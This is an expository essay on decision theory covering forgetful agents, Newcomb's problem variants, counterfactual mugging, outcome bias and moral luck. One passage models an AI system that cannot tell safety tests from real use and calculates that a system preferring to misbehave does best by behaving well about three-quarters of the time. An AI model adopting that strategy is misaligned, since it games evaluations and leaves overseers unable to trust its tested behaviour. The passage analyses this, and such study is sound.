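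A defender of judging acts at the time of choice might say that the woman's real mistake was to expect her other answer to be A. If she thought A and B equally likely, saying B would be worth $1.50 and saying A only $0.50. She should say B unless she is more than 75% sure that her other answer is A. This reply is sensible, and most people would surely choose B. But it explains how she might avoid the bad policy, not what is wrong with the policy once she has it. Under prior evaluation, the policy is bad because it yields $1, while always saying B yields $3.

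### How hard the best policy is to find

With one coin and two exits, you can find the best policy with a little algebra. Larger problems have one variable for each choice at each information set, and a policy's value is a polynomial in all of them. Tewolde and colleagues stress that, conversely, maximizing any polynomial with each variable between 0 and 1 amounts to solving the decision problem of some forgetful agent.

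That makes the general task very hard. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that deciding whether a forgetful agent can achieve a given payoff is NP-hard, and the later work shows that this remains true even if an approximate answer is enough. No known method stays fast on every problem as the problems grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An agent who never forgets and acts alone does not have this difficulty.

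Policies that pass the causal test are easier to find, because one only has to keep making small improvements until small changes no longer help. A computer can find a policy that approximately passes in a reasonable time, unless the approximation has to be extremely close. Policies that pass the evidential test are in between in difficulty: finding them is hard in general, but manageable if the agent has only a few acts at each information set.

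The causal test has another advantage in games between several forgetful players, because some combination of policies always passes it. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove this in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, which extends the one-act-at-a-time approach to such games. The usual standard requires that no player could do better by changing her whole policy, and sometimes no combination meets it. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a footballer who picks a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. She scores only if she picks the same side twice and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If she is predictable, the goalkeeper stops her, and if she picks at random each time, she would do better to settle on one side.

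Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 61 decision problems with forgetful agents, some with millions of decision points. In one group of problems, an AI system goes through safety tests that it can't distinguish from real use. In another, the agent looks for suitable people, such as blood donors, but has to forget everyone it has found unsuitable, to protect their privacy. The researchers generated the remaining problems at random.

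The testing problems have the same structure as the driver's. Suppose a system faces two tests and then real use. If it misbehaves in a test, it gets 0 and nobody deploys it. In real use, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. It would like to behave well in the tests and badly afterwards, but it can't tell which is which. If it behaves well with probability c each time, its expected payoff is

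c² × [c + 10(1 − c)],

which is highest when c is 20/27, or about 0.74. It would then get about 1.83 on average. So a system that always prefers to misbehave does best by behaving well about three-quarters of the time, provided it really can't recognise a test.

Gurobi, a commercial program that searches until it can guarantee the best policy, finished on only 28% of the 61 problems. The other methods look only for policies that pass the causal test. Standard gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises its value fastest, found such a policy in 72% of the problems, and a refined version called AMSGrad did so in 98%. The *regret matching* methods, which shift the odds towards acts that would have done better so far, generally found policies at least as valuable as those from gradient descent, and often more valuable. The basic version of regret matching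 matched the highest value that any method found in 70% of the problems, compared with 61% for AMSGrad, 44% for gradient descent and 36% for Gurobi.

These figures give some idea of how often the trap in the two-question example matters. Stable policies were usually good in these tests, with moderate losses in some cases. In the problems with detailed results, the faster methods found the best policy every time Gurobi finished and could confirm it. In some of the random problems, however, Gurobi had already found a better policy than the faster methods did when its time ran out. The faster methods' best stable policy was worth 0.65 in one such problem, compared with 0.69 for Gurobi's, and 0.68 compared with 0.72 in another. The researchers also constructed a problem in which all the faster methods settle on a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best.

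### Teams and machines

Tewolde and colleagues (2024) argue that prior evaluation suits AI systems and teams better than it suits people. A person may care most about how an act affects her present self, and a team has no such self. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an old interpretation of forgetting, from Isbell, in which the "driver" is an organisation whose members share the same interests but can't tell one another what they have done. If one employee stands at each exit, the organisation cares how the whole trip turns out, and neither employee has reason to care about anything else.

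A similar argument applies to AI systems, since a designer may make a system forget things to protect people's privacy, or run many copies that can't communicate. Tewolde and colleagues think such a system should judge each act by its effect on the result expected at the start, even though it can choose only for its present situation. This seems reasonable if the designer wants the best overall result, but less so for a system with its own interests at a particular time. Wei Dai had the same reservation about applying updateless decision theory to selfish humans.

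But the form of prior evaluation they recommend is modest. In their example, an agent remembers everything and follows a policy that takes her to the right with probability 1 − ε, where ε is very small. If she goes left, a different choice at the next point would gain her 1. Evaluated from the start, the expected gain from that change is only ε, because she goes left with probability ε.

The change of viewpoint affects how much the gain matters, but not which act is better. A computer that stops searching once the remaining gains are small enough may therefore leave a bad choice uncorrected in a situation that rarely arises. The change also spares the agent from forming beliefs about situations that her policy never leads to. An updateless agent, by contrast, lets cases she has ruled out change which act she prefers.

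## Which cases count, and how much

If cases that an updateless agent has ruled out can change what she does, it matters which cases those are and how likely each was. The hitchhiker should pay if more than one driver in a thousand can read her, and a storyteller can specify the proportion. Outside a story, the agent has to estimate such figures herself. Two people who both judge policies beforehand may then choose differently because they started with different estimates.

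### A predictor who may only toss a coin

The predictor in Bomb makes one mistake in 10²⁴ forecasts. Suppose the agent believes this almost completely, but thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that she never simulated anyone and tossed a coin to decide whether to plant the bomb. If his policy is to take Left even when he sees a bomb, he dies with a probability of about 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 1/20,000. With a life worth v dollars to him, that costs v/20,000 on average, while taking Right costs $100. Right is therefore the better policy if he values his life above about $2 million. Without the doubt, the threshold was $10²⁶. (This assumes that a genuine predictor would have shown her simulation a bomb. If she would have shown it an empty box, he should take Right on seeing a bomb anyway.)

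American regulators value a life at more than $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million, Left is the better policy only if the chance of a coin toss is below about 1 in 50,000.

A good record would soon rule out coin tossing, since a predictor who tosses coins has only about a one in a million chance of getting 20 forecasts right in a row. But the agent also has to trust that the record is genuine, that this is the same predictor, and that she treated him as she treated everyone else. More correct forecasts don't help much with those doubts. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recommends vetting anyone who claims to be a predictor, with randomised trials to check that she tracks people's decisions and not something merely correlated with them, such as a gene. The agent then weights each policy by the probability that she tracks him. With the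 remaining probability, he assumes that his policy makes no difference to what she did.

Under this method, doubt about the predictor matters little in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor tracks the agent perfectly with probability p, one-boxing gains $999,000 compared with two-boxing with probability p and otherwise loses $1,000, so it is better whenever p is above one in a thousand. Someone who is 99% sure that the predictor is a fraud should therefore still take one box. In Bomb, by contrast, someone who values his life as regulators do should take Right even if he is 99.99% sure that the predictor is genuine.

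The better policy depends on the average error rate, which may differ a lot from the most likely one. In a blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the demand is $1,000 and the threatened leak would cost the victim $1,000,000, so refusing is better if the blackmailer wrongly approaches fewer than 0.1% of refusers. Suppose a potential victim thinks there is a 90% chance that this rate is 0.05% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The average is 0.145%, so refusing costs $1,450 on average, while paying costs $1,000. She should pay, even though she is 90% sure that the error rate is low enough to make refusing better.

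Doubt also changes what the agent in Bomb should think when he sees the bomb. If he is going to take Left, there was about a 1 in 20,000 chance that a coin toss would put a bomb there, and a 1 in 10²⁴ chance that a mistaken prediction would. So he should be almost certain that a coin toss put it there, and that he is about to die even though nobody predicted his choice.

*Pragmatic FDT* objects that critics tempt readers to choose the safe option out of fear by setting death against $100, or ruin against $1. But when the stakes are that unequal, the safe option is often right, because no real person could be sure enough of the predictor. Someone who judges policies beforehand can therefore take Right in any version of Bomb that might actually happen. This doesn't resolve the dispute, since MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no doubts.

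### Newcomb's Revenge

So far the agent has been unsure about one predictor, but he might also meet others who reward different things. In 2026, Bentham's Bulldog objected to functional decision theory with a case in which a million dollars goes to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz had already described such a case, which he called *Newcomb's Revenge*, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*.

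In Newcomb's Revenge, Schwarz's version, the agent faces the same two boxes, but the demon who filled the opaque one tried to predict what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. She put in a million if she expected the agent to take both boxes there, and nothing if she expected the agent to take one. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, because what they do now makes no difference to her prediction. Those who would take both in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,001,000, and those who would take one leave with $1,000.

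*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies with a mirror case, *Newcomb's Apology*, in which the million goes to people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictors never err, the payoffs are:

| Problem | Would one-box in Newcomb's problem | Would two-box in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

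The post proposes scoring a decision theory by giving each problem a weight and adding up the weighted results. It gives Revenge and Apology equal weights because they are symmetrical. The million that one-boxers lose in one then cancels the million they gain in the other, and they score higher overall because of the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

Write n, r and a for the weights of Newcomb's problem, Revenge and Apology. One-boxers do better by

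n × $999,000 + (a − r) × $1,000,000.

The last two cases cancel only if a equals r. If an agent expects 20 Newcomb's problems, 20 Apologies and 60 Revenges in every 100 encounters, one-boxers average $400,800 and two-boxers $601,000. One-boxers come out ahead on average as long as r − a is less than 0.999n, so they can do better even if Revenge is somewhat more common than Apology.

One argument for equal weights is that we have no reason to expect either case more than the other. Schwarz infers from the same ignorance that we can't say which disposition would serve us better, since we don't know whether we are more likely to face Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge. Adding Apology to the list doesn't fully answer him, because not knowing which of two things is more likely is different from knowing that they are equally likely.

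Experience seems a better guide. A reader of Schwarz's post argues that people constantly judge others' character to decide whether to trust them, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This is plausible. An employer who wants honest staff might well reject someone who would cheat a driver. A gang might prefer that person, but there are fewer gangs than employers. Another commenter replies that real people also care about their integrity and reputations, so they may have ordinary causal reasons to cooperate in such cases. Either way, if experience shows that trustworthy people usually do better, the weights favour one-boxers, and the defence of one-boxing then depends on what our world happens to be like.

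The stakes matter as well as the frequencies. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* imagines a "Mini Newcomb" with prizes of $1 and $1,000, and a "Bloody Revenge" with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion that depend on what the agent would do in Mini Newcomb. One-boxing gains $999 in the first and loses $1 billion in the second, so it is the better policy only if the agent is at least about a million times as likely to face Mini Newcomb as Bloody Revenge. An agent who judges policies beforehand therefore can't decide what to do in Mini Newcomb without considering what else she might face.

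### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that every decision theory loses somewhere. Someone who always chose the alphabetically first act would beat everyone else if a predictor rewarded only people who chose that way. Their paper mentions a mind reader who pays people she expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem. So they claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in *fair problems*, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why anyone takes one box. Revenge doesn't count as fair because the prize depends on what the agent would do in a different problem.

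Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in an early essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, when he excluded a being who rewards people born with a certain gene regardless of their choices. But the distinction is hard to state exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT, and a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as the copy. Fiona always loses, while a causal decision theorist might win. The payoffs depend only on what people do, yet the game seems unfair to Fiona. It would be fairer to compare her result with that of a causal decision theorist playing against a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to make such swaps in general.

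*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses a stricter definition. The agent must know everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations she might be in, and predictors may respond only to her acts, not to the theory behind them. If a functional decision theorist knows that the forecast about Newcomb's problem will decide her prize in Revenge, she two-boxes in the simulation as well and wins $1,001,000. On this account, she loses only if the predictor deceives the simulated agent.

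A reader objects that the simulation would then no longer show what the agent does in an ordinary Newcomb's problem. That seems right, because the simulated agent would know that she may be answering on behalf of someone in Revenge, and the demon wanted to learn what she does in the ordinary problem. The stricter definition excludes Schwarz's case, and the functional decision theorist wins in a different case.

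Another reader proposes a definition that favours the other side, under which a problem is unfair if it punishes people for picking the act with the most useful effects. By this definition, Newcomb's problem is unfair, but ordinary conflicts such as the overuse of common land are not. Bentham's Bulldog likewise calls Newcomb's problem "unfair in precisely this way", since it ties the money to how someone decides. MacAskill thinks a theory gains little support from doing better in a class of problems that nobody has defined. He adds that each theory's supporters already claim it does best in the classic cases, by that theory's own notion of expected utility.

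The charge that each side picks the definition of fairness that lets it win is partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition also excludes Newcomb's Apology, a problem that FDT wins. But they distinguish Newcomb's problem from Revenge by claiming that the forecast in Newcomb's problem depends on what the agent does. A causal decision theorist denies this in the sense that matters to her, because she thinks that in both problems the demon rewarded a disposition before the agent had any choice to make. Whether Newcomb's problem meets the definition is therefore part of the original dispute.

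There is still a good reason to leave some problems out when comparing theories. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* mentions "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of what CDT recommends. It wins whenever someone tells the agent that A pays $10 and B pays nothing when the reverse is true. If every imaginable deception counts equally, no theory can do better than the others. But an agent choosing a policy for her own life doesn't need to define fairness. She can include unfair problems in her average and give them whatever weight they deserve. If Revenge were common enough, she would take both of Newcomb's boxes. MacAskill says that if the world burned functional decision theorists at the stake, he would hope his child adopted any other theory.

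### Paying for a coin that landed tails

Weights like these depend on when the agent assigns them, since she may learn a lot before she acts. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) provides the usual test of how much of that information she should disregard. Omega, a predictor that never errs or lies, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails. It asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She knew nothing about this before the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

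Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. After the toss, paying only costs her $100. Unlike the hitchhiker, she has received no benefit and never will. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theorists refuse, while updateless decision theorists pay.

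A reader of Nesov's post suggests a more ordinary version. A company sells lottery tickets for $100, and only two are left, one of which wins $10,000. You are out when the seller calls, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Many people would pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you still live next to Bob, and you may want him to do the same again. He also spent $100 on you, while Omega has spent nothing. The example supports repaying friends who take sensible risks for us more than it supports paying Omega.

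Repetition creates a similar problem for another argument. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if they imagined a world in which Omega made such offers regularly. But in that world, paying today may help someone collect $10,000 tomorrow, so a causal decision theorist might pay too. People's intuition about repeated offers is therefore no guide to a single offer.

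Other readers proposed a version with higher stakes, in which heads would have brought an enormous benefit to humanity and on tails Omega asks the agent to murder 15 people. One commenter answers that someone who seems to face this choice is more likely to have gone insane than to actually be facing it, and another points out that the same is true of anyone who seems to meet Omega. For an agent who judges policies beforehand, possible insanity is another case to average over, and it would count heavily against a policy of murder on request. If we stipulate that she is sane and Omega is genuine, she must either agree to the murders or find a limit on what a good average can justify.

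### How far back to go

Another comment on Nesov's post introduces No-mega, who is to Omega what Revenge is to Newcomb's problem. No-mega asks for nothing. It gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega, and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose an agent is certain to meet exactly one of the two, and each is equally likely. The values of her two policies then depend on when she compares them:

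| When she compares the policies | Paying Omega | Refusing Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Before either predictor appears | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| After Omega appears, before the toss | $4,950 | $0 |
| After the coin lands tails | −$100 | $0 |

Refusing is better when judged from the earliest point or the latest, and paying is better only in between. More generally, paying is the better policy from the earliest point if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. An updateless agent is not supposed to use what she has learned since the start, so she can't dismiss No-mega, as some readers did, because Omega is the one who turned up. If she may disregard No-mega because it didn't appear, a causal decision theorist will ask why she may not also disregard heads because it didn't come up.

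Demski would answer by counting only the possibilities in the problem's story, which contains a coin but no No-mega. This gives a definite result for each story, but it makes the right act depend on how much of the agent's history the storyteller includes. A real person's life has no marked point where the story begins.

The best argument for judging policies from before the agent had any evidence is that any later starting point leaves her wanting to bind herself. Suppose she judges policies by what she knew on her thirtieth birthday. If Omega tosses its coin a year later, she will pay. If Omega tossed the coin a year before that birthday and told her at once that it had landed tails, she will refuse to pay, because she already knew the result on her birthday. At 28, she would have wanted to bind herself to paying in that case too. If she judges by what she knew on her twentieth birthday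 instead, the same problem arises with coins tossed before then.

From that point she doesn't yet know who she is. *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018) observes that this resembles the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. In the post's example, a poor man tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before that, the poor man had resolved that if he were the rich one, he would give to the other if and only if he predicted that the other would do the same for him. He now asks the rich man for money. Someone who pays Omega seems to have much the same reason to pay the poor man.

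Some people will welcome this conclusion, but it is surprising for a theory about how an agent can best get what she wants. The rich man may care only about himself, and he was never in a position to make the bargain. He could refuse to go back that far, but then he would need a reason to stop at some later point that isn't also a reason to stop at the present.

Those who judge from the present can still say that the present is when the agent chooses and when she knows most. MacAskill doubts that we should judge a theory by how agents do in possible worlds they are not in. He adds that CDT and EDT could also do well by that test, depending on which worlds one may pick. But an agent who judges from the present will sometimes wish, like the hitchhiker, that she had been able to commit herself in advance.

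### Beliefs before any evidence

An agent who does go all the way back needs a *prior*, the statisticians' term for probabilities from before she had any evidence. Everyone agrees that Omega's coin had a 50% chance of landing heads, but there is no similar agreement about how likely Omega and No-mega were in the first place. She can't look up what she used to think either, because she began collecting evidence as an infant, when she had no opinion about predictors, so she has to work out her prior later.

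If she treats every kind of predictor she can think of as equally likely, her choice depends on which ones she thinks of. With only Omega and No-mega, she should refuse to pay Omega. A reader of Nesov's post adds a MetaOmega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would get nothing from No-mega. If each of the three has a probability of one third, paying is worth ($4,950 + $0 + $10,000)/3, or about $4,983, and refusing is worth about $3,333, so she should now pay. Adding a fourth predictor who rewarded refusers would change the answer again.

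Mathematics causes a different difficulty. Suppose Omega had used the millionth digit of π instead of a coin, with an even digit counting as heads. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can reasonably call it 50% likely to be even. But an ideal reasoner needs no evidence to do arithmetic, so she was never unsure. If the digit is odd, paying was never worth anything to her. To get a prior of 50%, she would have to disregard some of her own reasoning as well as her observations, and decide how much of that reasoning to disregard. Demski concedes that expected utility under the prior becomes unclear when the uncertainty is about logic, and says that Yudkowsky and Soares concentrated on such cases because they are the hardest.

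One could use an actual earlier self instead of the imaginary beginning. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the aim as "cooperating with your past self". But a person's past selves would not all have wanted the same thing. If she expected to meet either Omega or No-mega, her self from yesterday would have wanted her to refuse, while her self from a minute before the toss would have wanted her to pay.

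The hitchhiker can manage with a much vaguer prior, because she should pay whether she started out thinking that 1% of drivers could read her or 90%. To know how to answer Omega, she would have to know whether No-mega was less than about half as likely as Omega, and it is hard to see how she could find that out.

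## What a bad result shows about a policy

People are unlikely to learn from experience how common No-mega is, but they do learn how often ordinary policies fail. A bad result can be evidence that a policy is worse than they thought. Treating it as evidence is different from concluding that the policy was a bad one to follow simply because it turned out badly.

### One failed operation

A surgeon can use a new operation or an old one. The old one fails 10% of the time, and decades of records leave no doubt about that figure. According to the published trials, the new one fails 1% of the time. She is 90% confident in the trials, but thinks there is a 10% chance that they were flawed and that the true rate is 20%. By her estimate, the new operation has an average failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, so she uses it, and the first one she performs fails.

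In 1,000 situations like hers, we would expect 9 first operations to fail where the trials were right and 20 to fail where they were flawed. Her confidence in the 1% figure should therefore fall to

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 9/29, or about 31%.

She should now expect the new operation to fail about 14% of the time, and go back to the old one. If she kept using the new one, it would take about 14 successes in a row to restore her confidence to 90%, since even an operation with a 20% failure rate usually succeeds.

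She was still right to use the new operation on her first patient, when she could expect a failure rate of 2.9% instead of 10%. She could also have planned to try the new operation and return to the old one if the new one failed. That plan is also a policy, and it is better when judged beforehand than a policy that ignores failures. So people who judge policies beforehand can still learn from results.

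If she had been certain of the 1% figure, the failure would have taught her nothing about it, because no evidence can lower a confidence of 100%. Most thought experiments make the failure rate certain by stipulating it. The doctor with the blood test knows that 24 of her 40 positive patients will get the wrong drug, so she has no reason to change her policy when they do. In Bomb, seeing the bomb is not evidence that the predictor errs more than once in 10²⁴ forecasts, because the story rules that out. A real person who saw the bomb should doubt the figure, but would then be facing a different problem.

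Even an uncertain agent may learn little from a single loss. Suppose someone who often gets stranded thinks it equally likely that 1 driver in 100 can tell whether she will pay and that only 1 in 10,000 can. She pays a driver, then learns that he would have taken anyone. Her confidence in the 1-in-100 figure falls only from 50% to 49.75%, because under either hypothesis this fare would probably be wasted. She would have to waste 232 fares in a row before refusing to pay became the better policy.

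### Rating decisions after the fact

People often rate a decision lower because it had a bad result, even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for it in five experiments. A bad result can be a fair reason to rate a decision lower if it suggests that the decider knew of a danger and ignored it. To rule this out, they gave participants all the relevant information the decider had, including the probabilities.

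| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Average advantage of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 medical decisions | 0.7 points on a scale from −3 to 3 |
| 2 | 41 | 12 medical decisions | 3.5 to 5 points on a scale from −30 to 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 16 gambles | 9.9 points on the same scale |
| 4 | 29 | 12 medical decisions | 2.9 points on the same scale |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | Greater willingness after wins |

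One of the medical cases concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In the first experiment, a physician's decision to operate got an average rating of 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the participants whether results should count. Seven said no but still gave higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

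Hidden information was even less of a concern in the gambles, because a fair roulette wheel decided them. When a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, participants rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also considered what he had missed when he took the sure $200, rating that decision 15.1 on average if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won.

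In the fifth experiment, another student drew cards from two decks, and a red card won $20 for both people. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In two of the versions, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one, winning both times in one version and losing both times in the other. Switching made sense only after a loss. A red card from the unknown deck is evidence that it contains many red cards, and if every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance of another red card rises from 1/2 to about 2/3. Yet participants put more trust in the student who had made the worse decision. After the wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the other student choose for them and 1 became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

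Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) also found a large effect when they repeated the heart case online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In the 1988 study, each participant had rated both the success and the failure, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so this time each person saw only one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Ratings of the same decision by the patient averaged 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure.

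Aiyer and colleagues report the size of these effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. The effect was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original experiment, though the change of design makes the figures hard to compare. Among the 44 people who said that results should not count, the effect was 0.64, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

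The replication used only one medical case. It also had no group that rated the decision without hearing the result, so we can't tell whether successes raised the ratings or failures lowered them. But together the studies are good evidence that results influence how people judge decisions, even when people think they shouldn't.

The studies don't show that it is a mistake to count results when judging a decision. Participants in the replication mostly thought that results should count, with an average answer above 4 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Their opinions can't settle the question, but they go against the psychologists' view, although some participants may have meant only that a decision-maker should think about possible results.

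Baron and Hershey argue against judging decisions by their results because nobody can use a result to improve a decision they have to make before it happens. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us whether to judge a choice by what the agent knew at the start or by what she knew when she chose, since both come before the result. The agent in Bomb sees the bomb before he chooses, so someone who says he should take Right is not showing outcome bias. Neither is someone who thinks the hitchhiker should keep her fare. A critic would show outcome bias only by praising her for paying a driver who could read her and blaming her for paying one who couldn't, when she had no way to tell them apart.

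### Paying for results

An employer who can't observe her workers' decisions may still have good reason to pay them by results. Bengt Holmström (1979) worked out when she should, a result economists now call the *informativeness principle*. Roughly, pay should depend on a piece of evidence if it adds to what the employer's other evidence shows about what the worker did.

Suppose a landowner hires a manager. Careful work costs him effort that he values at $1,000, and it raises the chance of a good harvest from 60% to 90%. The owner sees only the harvest. On a fixed wage, the manager does better by being careless. If he gets a bonus of B dollars for a good harvest, he does better by being careful when

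0.9B − 1,000 > 0.6B, which means B > 3,333 or so.

If the owner could watch the worker, she would learn nothing more about his care from the harvest. She should then pay him for his care, since a bonus for the harvest would only make a cautious man's income depend on the weather. If she can't watch him but can see her neighbours' fields, his pay should depend on their harvests too, because a bad crop is stronger evidence of carelessness when the neighbours' crops are good.

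A bonus of $3,500 gives the manager good reason to be careful, so when the harvest fails, the owner can be fairly sure that he did his job and was unlucky. She should still withhold the bonus, because a manager who expected to get it after every bad harvest would have no reason to take care. Withholding the bonus penalises him for the result without implying that he decided badly.

### Two careless drivers

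Results seem to matter in a different way when someone gets hurt. In *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel discusses a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. Another driver is just as careless, but no child runs in front of him. Most people blame the first driver much more. Nagel finds this difference in blame hard to reconcile with the idea that we should judge people only for what they can control, but also hard to give up.

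People may blame a driver more for causing harm partly because harm is usually evidence of carelessness. Baron and Hershey make this point about a 1966 experiment in which people held a driver more responsible for an accident when it did more damage. They add that punishing severe harm more heavily can be a sensible general rule, since it is hard to know what a driver knew. But Nagel stipulates that his drivers are equally careless, so the harm can't be evidence of a difference in carelessness between them.

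We can also separate how well the drivers decided from what they now owe. The first driver owes the child's family an apology and compensation, and the second owes nobody anything, although both made the same bad decision about their brakes. This doesn't settle whether the first driver also deserves more blame, but someone who thinks he does can still agree that the two decisions were equally irrational. Moral luck therefore gives little support to judging the hitchhiker by which driver she happened to meet, especially since her payment harms nobody else.

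### Why ain'cha rich?

A single result may be luck, but luck mostly evens out over thousands of people. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem therefore argue that two-boxing is the worse policy, because two-boxers leave with far less money on average.

Both sides can treat this difference as evidence that the predictor is accurate. They disagree about whether it also shows that two-boxers choose badly. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the results for 1,000 people of each kind show what he has in mind:

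| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Box B was full | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
| Box B was empty | 10 people get nothing | 990 people get $1,000 |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers do better by $1,000 in each of the first two rows and far worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*. A hospital that takes sicker patients than its rival may have a higher death rate, even if it does better with both mild and severe cases. To judge the hospitals, we compare patients who were equally ill when they arrived. Two-boxers think we should likewise compare people who had the same amount of money in front of them. One-boxers can answer that the contents of box B depend on a forecast of the choice we are judging, whereas a patient's illness doesn't depend on a forecast of how well the hospital will treat it. The table doesn't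 show which comparison is right, because the two sides disagree about what to hold fixed.

Lewis himself calls the dispute a standoff. He wanted one-boxers to admit that a predictor could reward irrational choices, whatever rationality turned out to be, but he argues that evidential decision theorists can consistently deny this. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave a million for anyone she expects to make whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. Whether that choice is one-boxing or two-boxing, her offer makes it excellent news, so EDT recommends it and it is no longer irrational by that standard. Nobody can therefore knowingly face such a predictor. Bales, in *Richness and rationality*, also argues that the argument from wealth doesn't resolve the debate about CDT.

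### What a fair comparison holds equal

Evidential decision theorists also need some limits on the comparison. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe reminds Erica of a game in which both boxes were transparent. Erica saw that the box that could have held $1 million was empty. Their friend Fred saw $1 million in his and left the extra $1,000 behind. Fred ended up richer, but Erica thinks he chose badly. She says they faced different choices because they had different evidence, and that a fair comparison is between people with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires.

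A functional decision theorist would say that Fred chose well. If people may compare average wealth without Erica's restriction, EDT loses to FDT in the transparent game for the same reason that CDT loses to EDT in the ordinary one.

In 2008, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which EDT would do worse than CDT. In one version, the favourite wins nine games in ten. A bet on the favourite wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the underdog wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. Whichever she hears, betting on the underdog is better news, because she would win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. A bettor who follows EDT therefore always backs the underdog and loses an average of 70 cents per game, while one who follows CDT backs the favourite and gains an average of 70 cents.

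Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that Arntzenius's example is subtly incoherent and that he averages over the wrong population of acts. On the first point, a bettor in the version above could resolve to back the underdog if told she would win and the favourite if told she would lose. If the favourite was going to win, either announcement would then be false. On the second, among bettors told they will win, those who back the underdog do better, and the same is true among bettors told they will lose. An evidential decision theorist can therefore say that it is unfair to average over the two groups together.

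This resembles the two-boxer's reply to the argument from wealth, but the groups are different. An evidential decision theorist groups people by what they know when they choose, which for the bettors includes what the predictor told them. A causal decision theorist also groups people by facts they neither know nor can affect, such as what is in a closed box. An updateless theorist compares people only from the start, without grouping them by what they learn later.

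Wells (2019) described a more complicated game in which a follower of EDT is certain to end up poorer than a follower of CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein side with Ahmed's reply that the two players expect different things of themselves and so don't face the same decision. This reply fits Erica's definition of a fair comparison. But a committed one-boxer and a committed two-boxer also expect different things of themselves in Newcomb's problem. If that difference makes a comparison unfair, it may also undermine the original argument against CDT.

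Isaacs and Levinstein offer a simpler case against EDT. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. Before learning the result, he sees a lamp in each of two rounds, and he forgets the first round before the second begins. The lamp is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads, and otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the lamp show red in any later round. He knows he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

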